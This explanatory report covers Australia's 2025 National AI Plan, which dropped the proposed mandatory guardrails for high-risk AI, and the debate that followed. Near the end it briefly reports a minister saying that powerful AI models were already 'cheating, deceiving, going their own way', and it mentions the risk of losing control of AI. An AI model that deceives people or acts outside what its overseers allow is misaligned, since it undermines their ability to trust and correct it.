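# Australia's 2025 decision not to mandate guardrails for high-risk AI

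## What the 2024 proposal would have required

On 2 December 2025 the Australian Government published its National AI Plan, which imposed none of the ten legal duties the government had proposed fifteen months earlier for organisations that build or use high-risk artificial intelligence (AI). The plan relied instead on existing laws, backed by a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. In November 2026 the government partly reversed this decision by announcing mandatory safeguards for the companies behind the most capable models, with a bill to follow in early 2027.

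### From discussion paper to proposal

The ten duties began with a consultation. In a discussion paper released on 1 June 2023, the government asked whether Australia had the right arrangements for governing AI, and it took submissions until 4 August. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth from individuals, and also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

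The Australian Government replied in January 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). It reported that submissions broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm. Submitters disagreed about the remedy. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups more often wanted new laws or a dedicated AI Act. The government itself concluded that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms before they occurred, and it undertook to consult on mandatory guardrails, but not to enact them. In one passage it promised to consider *what* mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in a later one it promised to consider *whether* mandatory safeguards were appropriate.

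A temporary AI Expert Group with expertise in law, ethics, technology and First Nations values advised the department on the options. *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), published by the research centre ADM+S, lists three of the centre's professors among the members (Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson), along with Bill Simpson-Young, head of the Gradient Institute, another research body.

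On 5 September 2024 Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched a second consultation, this one on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. It ran for four weeks and was based on a proposals paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, by the lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024). Husic sounded surer of the outcome than his department did. The paper described options the government was "considering", while Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, told businesses that a voluntary standard also issued on 5 September would give them certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails".

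### What counted as high-risk

The guardrails would have applied only to high-risk AI. The department proposed two ways a system could qualify as high-risk, one for AI with known or foreseeable uses and one for general-purpose models.

For known or foreseeable uses, an organisation would have had to consider six principles together:

- (a) the risk of unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law, and to rights in Australia's international human rights obligations
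- (b) the risk to a person's safety or health, mental health included
- (c) the risk of defamation, of harm to a person's legal rights, or of other effects about as serious
- (d) the risk to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) the risk to the broader economy, society, environment and rule of law
- (f) the severity and extent of the impacts in (a) to (e)

Principle (f) would have largely determined which AI systems counted as high-risk. Plenty of ordinary software slightly affects someone's rights or interests, and the department wanted low-risk AI to develop largely unimpeded. So it asked organisations to weigh how many people a system might harm, how severe and likely the harm would be, whether it would fall harder on some groups, and how well any safeguards worked.

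The proposal's workplace examples illustrate what would count as high-risk. An automated CV-scanning service that determines whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Software that pre-fills payroll information from existing time and attendance data probably would not be. A rostering system could be high-risk if, for example, it took no account of an employee's caring duties. Facial recognition might be high-risk when used to decide whether someone can have a government service, but not necessarily when used to unlock their own phone.

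The weakness of this approach is that organisations classifying their own systems could have applied the same principles in good faith and reached different answers. The European Union's AI Act and Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act instead listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement. A list is easier to check but can cover harmless tools used in a named sector, and the EU had to write exceptions for narrow procedural tasks. The department leaned towards principles but asked which approach respondents preferred. It also asked whether Australia should ban some uses, and proposed to treat defence and national security separately.

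The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, with no such sorting step. It defined these models as ones that people can use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes", whether directly or inside other systems. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The department reasoned that nobody can list every use of such a model in advance, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it.

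The paper's definition of general-purpose AI is very broad and not quite consistent with an earlier passage, where the department confined the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models. Read literally, the definition covers a small model that a start-up adapts for several jobs as well as the largest systems in the world. The department asked whether the guardrails should cover every general-purpose model or only those above a threshold, which a scientific panel might set or which might depend on computing power (it suggested 10^25 or 10^26 "FLOPS"). The glossary defines FLOPS as a speed, operations per second, though thresholds of this kind normally count the total operations used in training. Canada's draft law covered all general-purpose models. The EU had two tiers, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that pose "systemic risk".

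### The ten guardrails

The duties would have fallen on developers and deployers. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications, while a deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. In the CV example, the software company is the developer and the employer who buys the tool is the deployer, though one organisation can be both. Each duty was meant to fall on whoever has the information and control to carry it out. For example, the company that trained a CV scanner can inspect its training data, but an employer who rents the scanner over the internet cannot. Dividing duties is harder when a deployer modifies a model, and the department asked how much a deployer should be able to change before the law treats it as a developer. The department also left open how to treat models that developers release for anyone to download and alter.

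The department described the guardrails as serving three aims: testing, transparency and accountability. Several of them serve more than one.

Under Guardrail 4, the main testing requirement, developers would have had to test a model before the system went on the market, using measures relevant to its purpose. For a facial recognition system, that would have meant checking accuracy across different social groups. After release, deployers would have monitored the system, and developers would have kept refining it based on deployers' reports.

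Developers of general-purpose models would have faced a heavier version of this guardrail. They would have had to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour, to find dangerous capabilities or properties that emerged unintentionally in training. They would also have had to evaluate the model's training data, architecture and weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour). This part of the proposal is the closest to what people now mean by frontier AI safety, but it has little detail. The department did not list the dangerous capabilities it meant under this guardrail or set a level at which a model would fail. The closest it came to a rule for when to stop was a remark under guardrail 2 that some risks might be so severe that an organisation "ought to reconsider" deployment.

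Guardrail 2 would have required a risk management process throughout a system's life. A developer of general-purpose AI would have had to address the risks of all its clients' foreseeable uses, while each client would have had to address only the risks of its own use. Under guardrail 3, developers would have had to track where their data came from, check its quality, obtain it legally, disclose its sources and keep it secure. They would also have had to keep child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery out of training sets. Deployers who added their own data would have had to take the same care with it. Guardrail 5 would have required meaningful human oversight. Developers would have had to build systems that a person could understand and interrupt, and deployers would have had to train the people overseeing them. The department accepted that a human cannot always watch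 a system in real time, and in those cases asked for a design that would let someone review and reverse its decisions afterwards.

Guardrail 6 would have required organisations to tell people when AI made or informed a decision about them, such as rejecting a job application, and when they were dealing directly with an AI system. Organisations would also have had to use "best efforts" to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable, for example with watermarks. The wording was deliberately soft because the department accepted that even the best watermarking had technical drawbacks. Guardrail 7 would have given affected people a way to complain or contest an outcome. It was the only one of the ten guardrails for which the department listed no duty on developers.

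Guardrail 8 would have required developers to tell deployers what a system could and could not do, what data it was trained on and what risks they knew of, with some protection for trade secrets. Deployers would have had to report serious failures to developers.

**Accountability.** Guardrail 1 would have required each organisation to publish how it governed its AI, including who was responsible for what, how it trained staff and how it planned to comply. Guardrail 9 would have required technical records that regulators could demand, covering design, testing, datasets, oversight and known limits. The department acknowledged that this could be a heavy burden for small firms and suggested letting them keep less detailed records.

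Guardrail 9 would also have required any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art general-purpose model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities to disclose the training run to the Australian Government. The department reasoned that the computing power used to train a model can be a significant predictor of its risk, so a government should know about the biggest runs. The precedent was President Biden's 2023 executive order in the United States. The department did not specify a threshold, a deadline or the agency that would receive the disclosure. It also did not explain how the duty would apply to foreign laboratories, a large omission because, as it observed, most highly capable models come from outside Australia.

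Guardrail 10 would have required a developer to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system and the organisation met the guardrails, before placing a high-risk system on the market. The developer would then have received a certificate it could show the public. The assessor would have used the records under guardrail 9 and the accountability process under guardrail 1. Organisations would have had to repeat the assessment periodically, and again if someone retrained the system or changed it in a way that significantly affected compliance.

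This assessment would be required before sale, like the safety checks for medicines and medical devices, and is the proposal's sharpest break with laws that mostly respond after harm. The department allowed for assessment by the developer, an independent third party, or a government body, and noted that the choice might depend at first on how many qualified assessors existed. The size of the change depends on that choice, because an outside assessor could block the sale of a CV scanner by refusing to certify it, while a company certifying its own scanner would produce useful documentation without an independent check.

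### Three ways to make them law

The guardrails had no penalties of their own. Enforcement would depend on the legal vehicle, and the department put forward three.

One option was to amend existing laws sector by sector. Each agency would review its own legislation and add any missing guardrails, which its existing regulator would enforce. The United Kingdom under Rishi Sunak had taken a similar approach. The department saw advantages in amending existing laws because businesses and regulators already know them, firms in a single sector are less likely to face duplicate rules, and the government can learn as it goes. But agencies might define the same things differently, and some might never make the changes because they lacked money or expertise. Reform could be slow, and a company working across several sectors could face several versions of the same duty. Agencies could also add pre-market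 duties only where the existing regime already allowed them, as therapeutic goods law does.

Framework legislation was the middle option. Parliament would pass a single law containing the definitions, the high-risk threshold and the guardrails, but those provisions would bind nobody until another law referred to them. Australia already has a similar statute, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard investigation and enforcement powers that other Acts can adopt. This approach would make regulation more consistent, with common definitions, a better fit with other countries' rules and fewer gaps for companies to exploit. However, each duty would still be limited by the scope and powers of the law that adopted it. The department warned that this could leave developers beyond the reach of those laws, and that many agencies would have to reform their laws at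 about the same time.

The third option was a new AI Act that would impose duties directly and have an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. A sector's own law could take precedence where it already met or exceeded the standard, as Canada's draft allowed for medical devices. The department said an Act would make enforcement consistent across the economy, regulate developers directly, align Australia more closely with the EU and Canada, and build up expertise in one place. It also said an Act could add complexity, duplicate obligations and make coordination between regulators harder, and that a regulator would need time and money.

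The department did not choose among the three options and asked respondents which they preferred, but it presented an Act more favourably. It said good legislative design could mitigate two of an Act's three drawbacks, whereas sector-by-sector amendment might need elements of the other two options to work fully. By the department's analysis, only an Act was certain to cover developers of general-purpose models, so dangerous-capability testing and training-run disclosure depended heavily on which option was chosen.

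### The voluntary standard

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) on the same day as the proposals paper, giving businesses ten voluntary guardrails they could use immediately. In *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*, Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024) at the law firm Clayton Utz described these guardrails as very similar to the proposed mandatory ones, except that an organisation could apply them at any level of risk. The idea was that companies would adopt the practices before the law required them.

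The standard lasted about a year. On 21 October 2025 the government published the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which condensed the ten guardrails into six "essential practices" and broadened the audience from deployers to both deployers and developers. In *Australia launches new AI guidance*, lawyers at White & Case called such an early replacement "somewhat surprising" and thought it put the mandatory guardrails in doubt as well. The National AI Plan followed six weeks later. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources now lists the 2024 standard as no longer in use and directs businesses to the Essential AI Practices, which are also voluntary.

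## The government's case for relying on existing laws

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) has three goals: capturing the opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. Actions 1 to 6 of its nine actions serve the first two goals and deal mainly with economic matters, such as data centres, research funding, skills and the use of AI in public services. Actions 7 to 9 serve the third goal by mitigating harms, promoting responsible practices and working with other countries on global norms.

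Under Action 7, the government kept established laws as "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and left each regulator responsible for harms in its own field. It relied on legal reviews, which were at very different stages, to find where those laws fell short.

The Treasury had finished its review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law. It found that buyers of AI products have the same protections as other consumers, though some definitions were unclear. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, says in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) that the definition of "manufacturer", for example, may need amending to clarify the duties of businesses along the AI supply chain. The government called such changes minor and promised to consult the states and territories about them. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical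 devices, reached a similar view of its own law. The plan describes the health department's broader review as in progress, although the final report had been public since July 2025, as the Australian Government (2026) later noted in its response to a Senate inquiry.

The government had ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining and was still consulting on other copyright changes. The Attorney-General was working on a modernised Privacy Act. Under a privacy reform already passed in 2024, from 10 December 2026 organisations must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. This partly overlaps with guardrail 6 but requires less. A rejected job applicant would have to look up the employer's privacy policy, whereas guardrail 6 would have required the employer to tell the applicant.

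Action 8 is voluntary. It promotes the six "essential practices" of October 2025 and a guide to labelling, watermarking and recording the origin of AI-generated content. Action 9 consists largely of international commitments, including joint testing of advanced models with other countries' safety institutes.

The main new body is the AI Safety Institute. Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation, and Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, launched the plan with a media release, also titled *National AI Plan*, in which they committed $29.9 million to set up the institute in early 2026. The April 2026 response lists $29.8 million over four years, then $7.9 million a year. The institute's job is to study "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how developers build it, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses it. It tests frontier models,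 publishes research and advises ministers and regulators, who are meant to report gaps in the law to it.

The Australian Government said the institute "will not be a regulator". If it finds a dangerous capability in a model, it can warn ministers and regulators but cannot order the developer to fix or withdraw the model. Guardrail 4 would have required developers to test their models before release.

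### Dropped or paused

The word "guardrail" does not appear in the plan, the launch release or the April 2026 response, and observers described the government's change of course differently. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called it a "major reversal" and took it as confirmation that Australia would not implement the guardrails. Weatherall had sat on the government's expert group. By contrast, 9News' *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* (2025) reported that the government had "agreed to pause" them. In *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, MinterEllison lawyers Burrett, Gordon and McQuillen (2025) told clients both that there would be no stand-alone AI Act and that heavy regulation was "paused".

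The word "pause" comes from a recommendation the Productivity Commission had made four months earlier. It suggests a firmer intention to return to the guardrails than the government expressed, since the plan sets no date or condition for doing so. The government chose a different approach and kept the option of legislating later.

### The government's reasons

The government's first reason is that Australia already has strong laws, most of them technology-neutral, meaning they apply whatever tool someone uses. An employer that discriminates against job applicants breaks the same law whether or not it uses a CV scanner. In April 2026 the government listed the laws it meant, including privacy, consumer, competition, anti-discrimination, workplace, online safety, corporations and administrative law.

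The government also argued that the regulators who enforce existing laws know their sectors. In the plan, the department described them as "best placed" to assess how people use AI in their fields and to adjust the rules. A medical device regulator, for instance, already knows how to judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe.

Where existing law fails, the government prefers a narrow fix. Its best example is the 2024 Criminal Code amendment on sexual deepfakes. AI had made such images easy to produce, so Parliament clarified that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers images altered or created with technology. The government was also planning to restrict "nudify" apps and to legislate a digital duty of care for online platforms. The deepfake amendment shows that a targeted law can work when the harm is easy to identify and someone is clearly responsible. It is a less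 useful model for harms that nobody has seen yet, which were the reason for the proposed testing of general-purpose models.

Business certainty is another part of the government's case. The department observed that companies are often unsure who is liable when they adopt AI, and said the government would respond by clarifying how existing laws apply. That uncertainty is a reason to settle the question, but it doesn't clearly favour doing so without guardrails. Husic had also appealed to certainty while preparing businesses for mandatory rules.

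Finally, the government presented the plan as a starting point. The department wrote that if bad actors or broader harms required more regulation, the government "will not hesitate to intervene". This position allowed for the frontier AI safeguards the government announced in November 2026.

The Senate committee had recommended dedicated AI legislation, but the government's April 2026 response did not directly explain why there would be no AI Act. The government grouped the recommendations by theme, called a "comprehensive regulatory approach" essential, and repeated that established laws would remain the foundation. A reader can infer that the government thought an Act unnecessary, but the response does not compare an Act's costs and benefits with those of the course it chose.

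### How the plan differs from the first legal option

The plan resembles the department's first legal option from 2024, but under that option agencies would have written the missing guardrails into their own laws. Employment or anti-discrimination law might then have required someone selling a CV scanner to test it and keep records. Under the plan, an employer whose scanner discriminates can still be liable afterwards, but the seller has no new duty to test it first. Agencies may add such duties if they see a need, but the plan does not require them to.

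### The Productivity Commission's argument

The Productivity Commission made the most developed case against mandating the guardrails. Its submission to the department's consultation, *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), set out a three-step test. Under this test, the government should first ask whether existing laws and regulators already deal with a risk. If they do not, it should ask whether it can clarify or amend those laws, or improve their enforcement. It should consider new regulation only if that fails and the benefits exceed the costs.

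The Commission wanted the government to measure risk against what would happen without the AI, rather than against zero risk. The right comparison for a self-driving car is a competent human driver, who also has accidents. An imperfect diagnostic tool may still help patients in a remote town that is short of medical staff, and a rule that keeps the tool out could leave them worse off. This is a fair criticism of the department's 2024 proposal, whose six principles for identifying high-risk AI included no such comparison.

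The department argued for testing general-purpose models before release because their uses are unforeseeable. The Commission saw the same uncertainty as a reason to wait for real problems, since it thought rules based on "speculated harms" would be too broad. Waiting makes sense if society can reverse or compensate for the harm, and the Commission suggested that existing negligence and consumer law may be adequate for such harms. Its argument is much weaker for harms that are severe and permanent.

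The Commission ruled out an AI Act because it expected overlap between regulators and years of uncertainty while courts interpreted new terms. It preferred either of the other two options. The department was concerned that sector regulators were under-resourced, and the Commission replied that the government should fund them properly before introducing new legislation.

By August 2025 the Commission's position had hardened. Its interim report recommended that the government review existing laws for gaps, pause the mandatory guardrails until then, and treat AI-specific rules as a last resort, according to a summary by the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025). The government was still preparing to regulate AI at the time, potentially through a dedicated Act, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The Commission's final report came out on 19 December,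 after the plan, so only the interim report could have influenced the decision.

In the final report the Productivity Commission praised the guardrails as voluntary guidance but gave three objections to making them compulsory:

- The proposal ignored what existing laws, or new technology-neutral ones, could do. This is overstated, since two of the department's three options worked through existing laws, but the department had not first established where the gaps were.
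- It would have treated general-purpose models above some unspecified threshold as high-risk, which could include everyday tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. In fact the department's proposal covered all such models, and the threshold was only a question it had asked.
- The guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and not outcomes. A company could follow every process and still cause harm, and in areas such as medical devices it would be repeating work that the law already required.

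The Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, had suggested reviewing existing laws and developing the guardrails at the same time. The Commission rejected this because the government would be designing the guardrails before it knew which gaps they needed to fill.

The Commission accepted that technology-specific rules are sometimes necessary. Australia requires each model of imported car to meet detailed design rules before it can go on the road, because general laws against causing harm would not be enough. Much of the disagreement over the guardrails is about whether advanced AI is more like cars or ordinary software in this respect.

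It also looked abroad, on the view that a country that imports most of its AI should follow international rules instead of writing its own, but there was no international consensus. Places with broad AI laws, chiefly the EU and South Korea, produced about 35% of the OECD's economic output, while places with no AI-specific law produced 49%. Canada's draft Act, one of the department's models in 2024, had lapsed before Canada's 2025 election.

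The government followed the Commission's conclusion more closely than its method, deciding to rely on existing law before checking much of it. The Commission wanted the reviews of that law finished urgently, and knew of only three completed ones, by the Treasury, the health department and the Therapeutic Goods Administration. The financial regulators it mentioned were monitoring AI but had announced no public reviews. In its plan, the government commits to keep assessing its laws but sets no deadline for finishing.

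### What the $116 billion measures

The Commission's estimate that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's GDP appeared in news coverage of both the interim report and the plan. The estimate multiplies the share of the economy that AI is expected to affect by the expected productivity gain in that share.

The Commission started from work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had estimated a gain of only 0.53% over ten years. It kept his assumption that AI could help with 20% of tasks. Acemoglu thought AI would be worth using for 23% of those, but the Commission raised this to 70%, because computing costs are falling and many firms can buy a ready-made tool. That gives 14% of economic activity. For each affected task it assumed a labour saving of 21.5%. In half of cases it assumed that AI would save capital as well as labour, for an average productivity gain of 16.4%. The rest is arithmetic:

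- 14% × 16.4% ≈ 2.3% growth in multifactor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital
- 2.3% ÷ 0.53 (labour's share of income) ≈ 4.3% growth in labour productivity
- 4.3% of a $2.67 trillion economy ≈ $116 billion

The Commission describes this as extra GDP "over the next decade", but the last step of the calculation takes a percentage of one year's GDP. The figure is therefore better read as an increase in annual output once the gains have arrived than as a ten-year total. The Commission considered its estimate conservative but very uncertain. A gain at the bottom of the published range would be worth about $26 billion.

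The $116 billion estimate compares an economy with AI to one without it, so it does not measure the cost of guardrails, which would not have removed AI from the economy. The Productivity Commission acknowledged that it could not estimate the effect of AI reforms directly. To do so, it would have needed to know how much the guardrails would change adoption. If they had cut the adoption rate from 70% to 65%, for example, the same formula would put the loss at about $8 billion a year. If they had made people trust AI more and use it more, the effect could have been a gain. The government wrote in the plan that Australia cannot seize the opportunities of AI if people do not trust it.

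The Commission's evidence that regulation is costly came mainly from studies of Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The studies found that European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to American ones, that technology venture investment fell by 24%, and that the number of new apps entering the market halved. These effects are large, though the Commission noted that most of the evidence was short-term. The privacy law also covers personal data across the whole economy, whereas the guardrails would have applied to high-risk and general-purpose AI. The evidence makes it plausible that the guardrails would have had a cost, but it is a poor guide to the size of that cost.

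### Industry, investment and politics

Industry did not reject regulation outright. The Australian Information Industry Association supported "clear, risk-based regulations" in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), provided they left room for innovation. By 2025, business groups and companies including the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council, Amazon and National Australia Bank wanted to delay mandatory rules until the government had reviewed existing laws. Westpac argued that banks already faced extensive regulation, much of which would apply to their use of AI. The Law Council of Australia supported the reviews but had reservations about pausing legislation.

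Several companies complained more about uncertainty over the guardrails than about the guardrails themselves. The AIIA told the Commission that unfinished legislation was creating a "wait-and-see" effect and dampening investment. The accounting software company MYOB asked for a timeline, a clearer definition of high-risk settings and an explanation of who in the supply chain would be liable. A decision for or against the guardrails could have addressed much of that complaint. Many large firms also said they already followed similar practices, which suggests that the burden of a mandate would have fallen mainly on smaller firms and come mainly from the formal conformity assessments.

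On launch day, a Sky News host asked the minister whether the government was going softly to avoid scaring investors. Ayres, in *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, answered "No" and said that the "primary reason" was a different one. His answer leaves open whether attracting investment was a secondary reason for dropping the guardrails. Reassuring global investors is a stated aim of the plan, and the department reported proposals for data centres that could exceed $100 billion. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch, in its *Media Release* (2025), concluded that the plan "folds to Big Tech". The group inferred this from the plan's contents, and the government has not conceded it.

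The change of minister is another possible explanation. The news report *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* says Husic had pushed for a stand-alone AI Act. Soon after Ayres succeeded him, the host in *Interview with Sally Sara, Radio National Breakfast* described Ayres as urging the country to "lean into AI". The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the government has not given it as a reason in the plan, the launch release or the April response. There is even less evidence of American pressure. Australia had agreed to develop a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States that would cover AI, and the US had no broad federal AI law, but the plan does not connect the deal to the guardrails.

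## The case for mandatory guardrails

The government made the fullest official case for the guardrails when it proposed them. In its September 2024 proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that consultations had shown Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The plan the department published fifteen months later relies on that system.

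The department faulted the system as a whole in the paper's summary, but in the body it referred only to areas where the law fell short for high-risk AI. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because the department accepted that privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law already applied to AI, and it drew its list of gaps largely from submissions. Nobody had yet gone through the statutes one by one, and the 2024–25 budget paid for reviews only in the priority areas of health care, consumer law and copyright.

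### The gaps in existing law

Many Australian laws are written for decisions made by people. When software makes the decision, it may be unclear whether the developer or the deployer is legally responsible. Many existing duties fall on deployers, even when the fault lies in a model they did not build and cannot inspect.

People also struggle to prove harm. To get a remedy, they have to show what happened and why, but they may not know that AI was involved, and even experts cannot always trace how an advanced model reached its answer. They can therefore have a legal right but no practical way to use it. The department added that in some cases the law offers only an indirect remedy or none.

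Few rules apply while a developer is training a model. Regulators have no routine way to learn what data went into a model or what risks its developer found. The department contrasted this with gene and nuclear technology, where specific rules govern development as well as use.

Duties differ by sector. The maker of a medical device has to satisfy a regulator before selling it, but the maker of recruitment software does not. Penalties vary, and it may be unclear which regulator should act. A company that sells one model into several industries can face several sets of rules, while some harms are not covered by any.

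The department concluded that Australia needed more duties that apply before AI is released, because AI can spread a mistake across the economy quickly and lawsuits are slow and expensive. It also cited the precautionary principle, under which regulators of medicines and chemicals act before the evidence is complete because the harm could be catastrophic. That argument is strongest for irreversible harms, such as the use of AI to make weapons. It is weaker for a biased CV scanner, where a better argument for acting before release is that most victims will never find out about the bias.

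### A rejected job applicant

A CV scanner trained on a company's past hires, who were mostly men, can learn to rank women lower for engineering jobs. The department cited a real example, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men.

A woman whom the scanner rejects has rights under two laws. The Sex Discrimination Act 1984 forbids sex discrimination in hiring, including indirect discrimination, in which an employer sets a condition that disadvantages women and cannot show that it is reasonable. She can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle the dispute, and if that fails she can seek compensation in a federal court. The Fair Work Act 2009 also forbids employers to refuse someone a job because of sex, race, age, disability or certain other attributes. Once she alleges this in court, the employer has to prove that her sex was not a reason.

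Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told a Senate inquiry that discrimination law already covers advances in technology, and that specific regulation should be introduced where AI creates a real gap. Her evidence is in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the inquiry's November 2024 report.

The applicant's main problem is finding out whether the scanner discriminated against her. A rejection email will probably not mention the scanner. Indirect discrimination is a pattern across a group, and she cannot see how the scanner scored anyone else. Once she has a case, the Fair Work Act helps her by putting the burden of proof on the employer, but that burden concerns the employer's reasons, and a manager who trusted the scanner's ranking may have had no discriminatory reason.

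Privacy law helps a little. She can ask an organisation for the personal information it holds about her, which might include her score, but the organisation can withhold some commercially sensitive evaluations. The Privacy Act has also long exempted most small businesses. The disclosure duty that starts on 10 December 2026 covers only general privacy policies, so it will not require anyone to explain to her why the scanner rejected her.

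The Senate inquiry recommended a right to request meaningful information about automated decisions. In its April 2026 response, the Australian Government said it was considering such a right as part of a framework for automated decisions in government services. That framework would not obviously help someone applying to a private company.

Under the guardrails, the scanner's developer would have had to check its training data for bias, test its performance and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The developer would also have had to tell the employer about the scanner's limits. The employer would have had to monitor the scanner, train whoever oversaw it, tell applicants that AI had informed the decision and give them a way to challenge it. Both would have had to keep records that a regulator could demand.

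With those duties in place, the developer might have found the bias before the scanner rejected anyone. If not, the applicant would at least have known there was something to challenge. She would still have needed discrimination law to win compensation, and the department intended that law to continue to apply alongside the guardrails. The protection would also have depended on how good the test was, and the department set no level of bias at which a scanner would fail.

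The ban on discrimination needs no special version for AI, but applicants lack information, and developers have no duty to look for bias before selling a product.

Existing law already requires prevention in some fields. Therapeutic goods law does so for medical software, and the Online Safety Act does so for some generative AI. Since March 2024, an enforceable code has required search engines to take steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-enabled results. A standard registered in June 2024 requires risk assessments and other measures from the highest-risk generative AI services. These rules are good evidence for the government's view that existing law can adapt. But they exist because the Online Safety Act lets its regulator register such codes and standards, and they cover only the most seriously harmful content. Discrimination law has no equivalent for recruitment software.

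### The Senate committee's recommendation

The department had not chosen among its three legal options, but the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence went further. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) made 13 recommendations, the first of which was a dedicated AI Act covering the whole economy.

The committee rejected sector-by-sector amendment because it expected the result to be inconsistent. If the government reformed some areas first, protections in others could "fall through the cracks", and Parliament would have to keep updating many separate laws as the technology changed. A single Act would still allow targeted changes to other laws. The committee conceded that an Act might duplicate some duties but thought that better coordination, wider coverage and consistency with other countries outweighed this. The benefit of international consistency has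 since shrunk, because Canada's draft Act, one of the committee's models, lapsed within months.

The committee also wanted the law to name general-purpose models as high-risk, along with AI that affects people's rights at work, which would have settled whether the CV scanner was high-risk. Its view of general-purpose models was partly shaped by its hearings with Amazon, Meta and Google, which it accused of avoiding questions about their training data. Some of these companies objected that compliance would be burdensome. The committee replied that a firm able to build such a model could afford to follow the rules.

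Two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented in part, mostly over which law to use. In *Dissenting report*, they said they would accept an AI Act only as a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill. They thought an Act would inevitably reduce productivity, and they objected to treating all AI that affects people at work as high-risk. But they called the government's inaction "a disgrace" and quoted its admission that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms.

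Other committee members wanted more. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024), the independent senator urged the government to introduce guardrails legislation in the next sitting period. The Australian Greens thought the focus on high-risk AI gave too little attention to everyday uses, which also carry some risk.

### How critics received the plan

The Australian Science Media Centre gathered researchers' comments on the National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, in Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025). These individual views cannot show what most experts thought, and several contributors supported the government. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, welcomed an approach that starts by looking for gaps. Melissa McCradden, an ethicist, said that strengthening existing systems is often the quickest way to protect people.

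The new AI Safety Institute partly met an earlier request from safety advocates. Greg Sadler, chief executive of the policy group Good Ancestors, told the Senate committee in August 2024 that Australia needed an institute like Britain's to study the risks of frontier AI. He pointed out that the existing National AI Centre also had to promote adoption, which can compete with safety. Pocock quoted this evidence when asking the government to fund a national AI safety centre.

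After the plan came out, critics focused on what the institute could do with its findings. In comments published by Scimex, David Tuffley of Griffith University saw no clear regulatory power and no consequences for bad actors. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney welcomed the institute but said its advice must feed into rules with "real teeth". Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked why technology companies should regulate themselves when drug companies may not. Walsh argued that social media had already shown the danger of regulating only after the harm was done.

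The case for mandatory guardrails is strongest for frontier AI. The Senate committee warned that such models might be able to help design chemical weapons, and no court could compensate for a successful attack. Armin Chitizadeh, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, compared releasing AI and fixing it later to discovering that a finished house is sinking. The department had less evidence on the most extreme risks. In 2024 it said the likelihood and severity of losing control of AI were unclear because researchers had done little work on the question.

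By July 2026 the government was speaking more like its critics. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reported a speech in which Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Charlton presented the institute as part of the answer, but Weatherall thought the situation called for more ambition.

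Most frontier developers are overseas, which is a practical difficulty for the safety case. Chitizadeh acknowledged that a country acting responsibly on its own may bear the cost while others profit, and proposed an international agreement. The Kingston AI Group, in evidence to the Senate committee, preferred a public body to audit AI companies' claims about their products, since Australia could not easily regulate an industry based elsewhere. Australia can still set conditions on products sold to Australians, as it does with imported cars, but a developer might then withhold its product.

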